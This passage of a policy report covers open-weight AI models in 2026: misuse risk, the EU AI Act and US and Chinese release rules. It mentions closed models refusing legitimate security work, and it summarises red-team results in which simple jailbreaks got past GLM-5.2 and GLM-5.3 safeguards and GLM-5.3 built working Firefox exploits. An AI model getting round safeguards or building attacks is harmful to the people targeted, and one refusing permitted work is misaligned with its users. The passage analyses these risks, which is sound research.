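The lag may also understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, but a determined attacker would. More importantly, CAISI tested the closed models without their outer misuse filters, which an ordinary criminal can't switch off. For someone OpenAI and Anthropic would refuse, the best open-weight model may already be the most capable one available, even if it is half a year behind.

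### How much the refusals prevent

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals by first sending it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which an agent builds an exploit, without stating any malicious purpose, and it refused none of them.

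This explains an apparent contradiction with another study. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work could be used for. Refusing based on what the work could be used for can also block legitimate work, since a bank's own security team needs to test exploits against the bank's systems.

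GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI describes all these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it tested only attempts made through prompts. Someone who runs the model privately can remove the refusals entirely. Better refusals in an open-weight model would therefore stop careless or casual misuse, but do little against a capable group.

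### Biology

Biological misuse is harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anyone who publishes a model's weights has to assume that most of these safeguards will fail, and judge how dangerous the model would be without them.

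Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what the model could do after deliberate tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarizes the results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, although answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

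According to Zhang, OpenAI's paper concludes that the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI expected the addition to be small and went ahead with the release. This is an argument from marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get. The argument is reasonable for a single model, but each release raises the baseline for the next one. If ten developers each add a small, justifiable risk, the total could still be large.

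Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open-weight models have since passed Opus 4.6 on general indexes, which is a reason to test them, though they may not match it in biology.

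Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a more lasting protection, because the model then learns less of it. Researchers at EleutherAI and AISI tried this in 2025 with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and they remained poor at the dangerous topics even after a lot of further training on them, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3. The method would be harder to apply to cybersecurity, because an attacker mostly needs the same programming knowledge as any software engineer.

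### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could test it in the meantime. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

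Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with more fine-tuning, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months. Other groups with enough money and expertise could also train a published model further, so testing any open model on release day can't establish the limit of what it may later do.

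Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these protections, only the training is included when someone downloads the model. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people would use or modify the model once the weights were public.

The model's weights came out in late August. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. But the general finding agrees with the government testers' results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

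A more concrete result followed in October. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the code of its Firefox browser some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 identify the flaws from those fixes. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user only had to open a web page for an attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

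This weakens the most reassuring evidence from the summer. In July, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that the threat might be smaller than feared. Three months later, an open-weight model was building real browser attacks. In the Firefox case, even a bank that installs every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed, and only software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

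The two-week delay was too short for most of the world to prepare. A few partners had time to look for flaws, but there was hardly enough time for suppliers to fix them and for hospitals to install the fixes. A delay of several months might have helped, though Z.ai would also have lost customers.

### The case for releasing the weights anyway

Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face investigated the July breach of its systems with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux operating system. The company also offers to scan open-source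 projects for their maintainers.

Z.ai's scores give this argument some support. GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding flaws, which is what defenders need most, but is clearly worse at building exploits. A defender who finds a flaw can also have it fixed for every user, while an attacker has to exploit it one victim at a time.

The usual reply is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to protect everything. Zhang adds that AI tools still make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them in critical systems, and cites an early poll of experts that suggests the balance may favor attackers in the short term. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

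Both have a point, and who benefits probably depends on how quickly they can fix their software. A browser maker with hundreds of engineers can use GLM-5.3 to find its own flaws and fix them within days. A hospital with old scanners, whose software only the manufacturer may update, gets little from the same model and faces the same attackers. Better AI could therefore make software safer overall but still leave hospitals worse off for some years.

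Research is a less disputed benefit. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to weights. Scanners that look for hidden backdoors also need a model's files. If developers published only weak models, outside researchers could study only those.

One developer holding back may also make little difference. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users. Lambert, whom traeai quotes, called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of these capabilities.

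The argument that withholding GLM-5.3 would have been pointless is convincing for finding flaws. An August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, almost the same as GLM-5.3, so withholding GLM-5.3 would have changed very little. The argument is much weaker for building exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, far below GLM-5.3's 54.4%, so attackers would have had to wait for another developer to close the gap. The wait might have been only a few months, but preparation time consists entirely of delays like this one, so it is inconsistent to value that time and call the delay pointless.

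### Institutions on both sides

Hospitals and banks benefit from open-weight models but are also among the most likely victims of their misuse. A hospital can't reduce that risk by avoiding the models, because attackers can get their own copies. It can use a local model to search its logs and check its software, and it can plan for attackers to have the abilities of today's closed models within about half a year. For most institutions, installing updates faster and replacing unsupported systems will matter more than which model they choose.

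If governments restricted future releases of open models, attackers would keep every model that is already public, and a law-abiding hospital might have no newer model to run on its own server. But attackers would also have to wait longer for a better model.

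## Rules on releasing and using open-weight models

Governments have so far done little to stop developers from publishing model weights, but they have done more to stop public bodies from using Chinese models. This matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese. A private hospital in Europe or the United States can still run almost any model it can download, while an American federal agency has fewer to choose from. The models available to them next year will depend partly on how the EU treats the largest models, on Chinese export policy, and on whether a few American companies keep publishing weights.

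### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. As a rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates that figure with about a billion parameters, so the test covers most models in this report. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based elsewhere also need a representative in the EU.

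Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying.

Many open-weight licences fail this test. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) rule out licences that require users above a certain size to get extra permission, or that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it requires a separate agreement from some hosting businesses. GLM-5.3's probably doesn't either, because it requires a security review for very large companies. Models under MIT or Apache 2.0, such as DeepSeek's, Qwen and gpt-oss, can qualify.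 Licences may restrict dangerous uses if the limits are proportionate and objective, so Amazon's ban on bypassing Ergo's safeguards doesn't necessarily disqualify that model by itself.

Moonshot AI must therefore document Kimi K3's abilities and limits for companies that build on it, while the developer of a model with a more permissive licence may not have to. A tax office that chooses the more permissively licensed model may have to do more of its own testing.

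### The threshold for systemic risk

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider of such a model must test it against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft, although this last duty seems ill-suited to a model that anyone can download.

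Epoch AI's estimates show how poorly training compute now tracks ability:

| Model | Access | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

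GPT-4 is over the threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is well under it despite scoring 22 points higher than GPT-4. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but it would have to be more than six times too high for GPT-5 to fall below the threshold.

Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token, multiplied by the amount of training text. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token and K3 uses 104 billion. If Moonshot AI trained both on the same amount of text, K3 took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. K3 would be below the threshold only if Moonshot trained it on little more than half as much text as K2.5, which is unlikely. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. Another open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, is already on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵, but Meta released it before the rules began, so Meta has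 until August 2027 to comply.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above the threshold will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Commission has a legal duty to update the threshold when technology requires it, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April 2026. A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier. It would still miss efficient models like Kimi K2.5, which the Commission can bring under the same rules only by designating them individually for their capabilities.

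The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

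The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model. For a closed model, a recall would end the service. A recalled open-weight model would still run on a hospital's server, but the hospital would have to justify the model's continued use to its own supervisors.

A developer that pulls out of Europe could cause more trouble than a recall. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU counts as the model's provider. Meta did something similar with Llama 4, whose licence withheld the rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU. If Moonshot AI did the same with a future Kimi, a German hospital that used it anyway would breach the licence and take on duties it couldn't realistically meet to evaluate a model with trillions of parameters.

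### When fine-tuning makes an institution a provider

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model is very unlikely to turn an institution from a deployer into a provider, although legal departments often worry that it will. The Commission's guidelines apply the provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold for such a change is a third of the compute used to train the original model.

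Suppose a hospital fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on 10,000 records of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and this model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token:

6 × 5.1 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of the original training compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than two million times what the hospital would use. If the hospital didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³ operations, still more than 50,000 times the hospital's compute. An institution that crossed the limit would mainly have to document its own changes and data, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

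The rule is convenient for hospitals but a weak safeguard. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly change what an open-weight model can do. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so someone who did it would stay far below the limit. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

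An institution is much more likely to become a provider because of what it builds. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications. An organization that builds a model into a system and puts it into service may be that system's provider. If Bonn's hospital turned its writing assistant into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, it could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's parameters. It would face the same duties if it built the tool on a closed model.

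Mondaq reports that the compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in medical devices and other regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

### Release rules in the United States and China

The United States encourages open-weight release and has no binding federal rule against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting duties for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly supported open-weight models.

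The White House has since set up a voluntary framework under which it reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly excludes open models so far, according to The Next Web. If the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities before release, open models need the review more, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter after release. A bank that wants a government assessment of an open-weight model has to wait for CAISI to test the model after its release.

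China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers have duties on content, data and privacy, and some must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of release policy, reports that the rules exempt research and internal use and give Beijing no power to recall copies of models abroad.

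On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

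The draft therefore poses little risk to a hospital that has already downloaded Kimi K3. Its access to its next model is less certain, because a ministry can refuse or delay even a simplified licence. There is no sign of either so far, and Moonshot AI released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after the proposal.

### Which bans cover a local copy

Most official restrictions on Chinese AI name DeepSeek, and many date from early 2025, when its chatbot suddenly became popular. They differ in whether they apply to the chatbot or to the model itself:

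| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Processing of Italian users' data | Not affected |
| Australian government direction, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Products, apps and web services | Unclear |
| Czech cybersecurity warning, July 2025 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Apps, website and API | Allowed if fully local and open to analysis |
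| US Homeland Security order, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Products and services, including those built on DeepSeek's models | Probably covered |

The Czech approach makes the most technical sense for data protection because DeepSeek never receives the prompts that staff enter into an isolated local copy.

The American order is the broadest. The Department of Homeland Security issued it in late July and made it public on 19 October. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, stop buying them, and check what other vendors' software runs on. They can ask for exceptions. One of the department's reasons, that DeepSeek's servers are in China, doesn't apply to a local copy. But the department also objected to the models themselves, which it said "present multiple threat vectors", and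 warned of malware. An agency should assume the order covers weights on its own server unless the department says otherwise.

The order doesn't name Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.ai, whose models present much the same risks. It also doesn't bind private institutions. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs must comply, but a private hospital can still install DeepSeek V4.

The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the ban could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A vendor that sells the same product to federal agencies and private hospitals will probably not maintain two versions. According to The Decoder, Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicts that the Trump administration will create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models instead of banning them. OpenAI would benefit from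 that outcome, but the prediction fits what has happened so far.

The Commerce Department has considered going further by adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). This would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. The list normally restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so it is less clear what would happen to weights that a bank already has. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had taken no such step by mid-October.

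A bank that runs a Chinese model should still keep a tested American or European one ready in case of a ban.

### The lag without Chinese models

Refusing Chinese models used to put an institution much further behind the closed frontier than it does now. At the end of May 2026, the strongest American open-weight model with an ECI score appears to have been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8. A closed model, o3-mini, had passed that level on 31 January 2025. An institution limited to American models was therefore at least 16 months behind the closed frontier, compared with about six months for one that could use Kimi K2.6.

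By 3 December, Amazon's Ergo had cut the lag for American open-weight models to 177 days, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Avoiding Chinese models now added less than three months to the lag, down from more than nine. The two figures come from different indexes, which may explain some of the change but probably not all of it. Meta, Reflection and Amazon all released much stronger open-weight models in the autumn.

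A three-month lag can still make a large difference on hard tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, so Claude's odds of success were three times as high. Ergo cost a tenth as much to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

An institution that wants a European model has fewer options. The obvious candidate is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among all open-weight models, so Large 4 is presumably more than three months behind the closed frontier, and it may well be further behind than Ergo. A public body that requires a European model should test Large 4 on its own work before assuming that the American figure applies.

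Institutions with smaller servers face the same problem. Among models that fit on one or two processors, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 are American, but the Chinese Qwen3.8-27B did much better than gpt-oss-120b at writing rules to detect intruders.

### Public money and purchasing

Institutions that avoid Chinese models depend on a few companies' willingness to publish open models. Meta has changed course twice in 2026 and could do so again. Governments could make the supply steadier by paying for open models, but they have spent little so far.

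In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to develop fully open models for science, in a project led by the research institute Ai2. OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres, began the same year with €37.4 million. By comparison, the largest cloud companies together made about $150 million in capital investments every two hours in early 2026.

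Public funding on this scale can produce models with disclosed training data, which the leading open-weight developers don't offer, but it won't produce a rival to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A tax office that only needs to sort letters may value that disclosure more than a higher benchmark score. Computing time may help more than grants. The EU plans to put €20 billion towards very large AI computing centres, but these may not lead to good models, and developers may not publish the weights.

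Purchasing rules may matter more. Commey reports that a US national security memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit their mission or security needs. The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing the systems they rely on. Agencies can meet that condition more easily with a downloaded model than with a service, so American developers of open-weight models may gain a large customer.

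China supports open models at home with domestic chips, computing and data, and promotes them abroad, especially in poorer countries. The US restricts chip exports to China, though it eased some of the limits in January 2026. Commey points out that these controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. If the controls work, the models that European hospitals download will also improve more slowly.

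### Open release and release by risk

The simplest proposal is to let developers publish any model they like. Its supporters cite privacy, independent inspection, competition and local control, which are also the reasons a hospital runs its own model. They add that attackers can usually get a comparable model elsewhere, although a release most helps the attackers who can't.

Ball makes a different case against open weights, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because cheap models discourage investment in better ones. Even if this is true, it is a concern for investors and doesn't show that hospitals or the public would be safer with fewer open models.

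Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiers, under which a developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable, and would otherwise restrict access. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that some of the most downloaded open models are about 400 times as large as others. A single rule would be too strict for the small models or too lax for the large ones.

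A tiered system would have little effect on most hospitals, because the small models they can run would stay in the lowest tier. The top tier is harder to regulate. Tests can't prove that a model is safe, so regulators might approve every frontier model or none, depending on how cautious they are. The tiers also need a government that can enforce them, because licence terms alone are not enough. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers put Meta's models to military use despite an explicit prohibition.

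### Whom withholding delays

Commey's study turns the dispute into a mathematical model. If a developer withholds a powerful model, each group has to find a substitute, by stealing it, distilling it, or waiting for another developer's release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. Publishing the weights at once gives the model to everyone who would still have lacked it.

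In Commey's baseline, when a model's weights are withheld, skilled attackers such as state agencies get the capability elsewhere at a rate of 0.95 a year, and ordinary defenders such as hospitals do so at a rate of 0.70. After one year, 39% of the skilled attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack it, so withholding would have held back a larger share of the defenders. However, it stops nearly all casual attackers, because they have almost no other source.

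To compare policies, the model adds up the harm from attacks, the benefits of wider access, and a one-time cost for releases that nobody can reverse. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and again with wider ranges:

| Policy | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
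| Controlled access only | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages count how often a policy wins across assumptions Commey chose. They aren't probabilities, and they change a lot when the assumed ranges change. Commey also assumes that open release brings society several times the everyday benefit of controlled access. Controlled access won 31.5% of the time when that advantage was reduced and 6.5% when it was large. Someone who doubts the benefits of openness could therefore use the same model to argue for withholding weights.

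Commey's results weaken the common argument that a developer can justify withholding a model by showing that it is dangerous. The developer also has to show that withholding the model would make the attackers it fears wait longer than the hospitals it hopes to protect. Nobody has measured these waiting times.

### A head start for defenders

Under a third proposal, selected defenders get a model first and the public gets the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A head start only helps if defenders finish putting protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives the chance of that as

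μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, λ the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. Many hospitals are slower, so the second column assumes an average of two years:

| Head start | Defenders who need 5 months | Defenders who need 2 years |
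|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% |
| No public release | 72% | 34% |

On these assumptions, Z.ai's two-week delay was close to useless. A six-month delay would help software companies a lot and hospitals much less. Even withholding the model permanently would protect only a third of the slow defenders in time, because attackers would find another model before the rest were ready.

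The best head start in Commey's baseline is 1.72 years, but this isn't a recommendation, because Commey's model allowed no more than two years. Open models trail closed ones by three to six months, so a developer that waited 1.72 years would publish a model nobody needed. A sensible release plan would depend on milestones, such as how many suppliers have shipped fixes, rather than on a date. It would also have to include suppliers of hospital equipment.

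The proposal also has a commercial problem, because early access is valuable and the developer decides who gets it. A small clinic is unlikely to be chosen.

### Limits above a capability threshold

Anthropic favours rules that require more testing and security as models become more capable. In Senate testimony in 2023, OpenAI supported licensing or registration for the most capable models. Rules based on capability would leave most open-weight models alone and focus on the few that might help someone build a weapon. They would also avoid the EU's mistake of measuring training compute when the concern is what a model can do.

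But a model's ability isn't enough to decide whether to publish it, as Commey argues, because the added danger depends on what attackers can already get. A threshold also works only if it applies in the countries where developers publish. OpenAI warned in its testimony that the rules would need international coordination. Without China's agreement, an American limit could stop Amazon from releasing a successor to Ergo while Moonshot AI released a successor to Kimi. Attackers would lose almost nothing, but a federal hospital that isn't allowed to use DeepSeek, or a bank that avoids all Chinese models, would have to keep using an ageing model.

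China's draft export controls make an agreement between the US and China slightly more plausible, because a government that licenses open-source exports could refuse to license a dangerous model. But the draft also has other purposes, and the two governments are in open dispute over DeepSeek. After the US ban on DeepSeek became public, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against harm to Chinese interests (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

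The developers' positions also match their business interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would lose customers to free ones, while Meta has said that it benefits when others build on its models. Any of them may still be right, but a government shouldn't treat a developer's preferred policy as a neutral assessment of risk.

Regulated institutions could still have local models if the publication of model weights were limited. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model inside their own boundary without anyone publishing it. Mistral already licenses closed models for customers' own servers, and Amazon now installs Claude in customers' data centres. A large bank could manage with this kind of arrangement. A small hospital would need a cheaper version, with a contract that let it keep the model if the supplier withdrew. At present,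 only downloadable models offer that.
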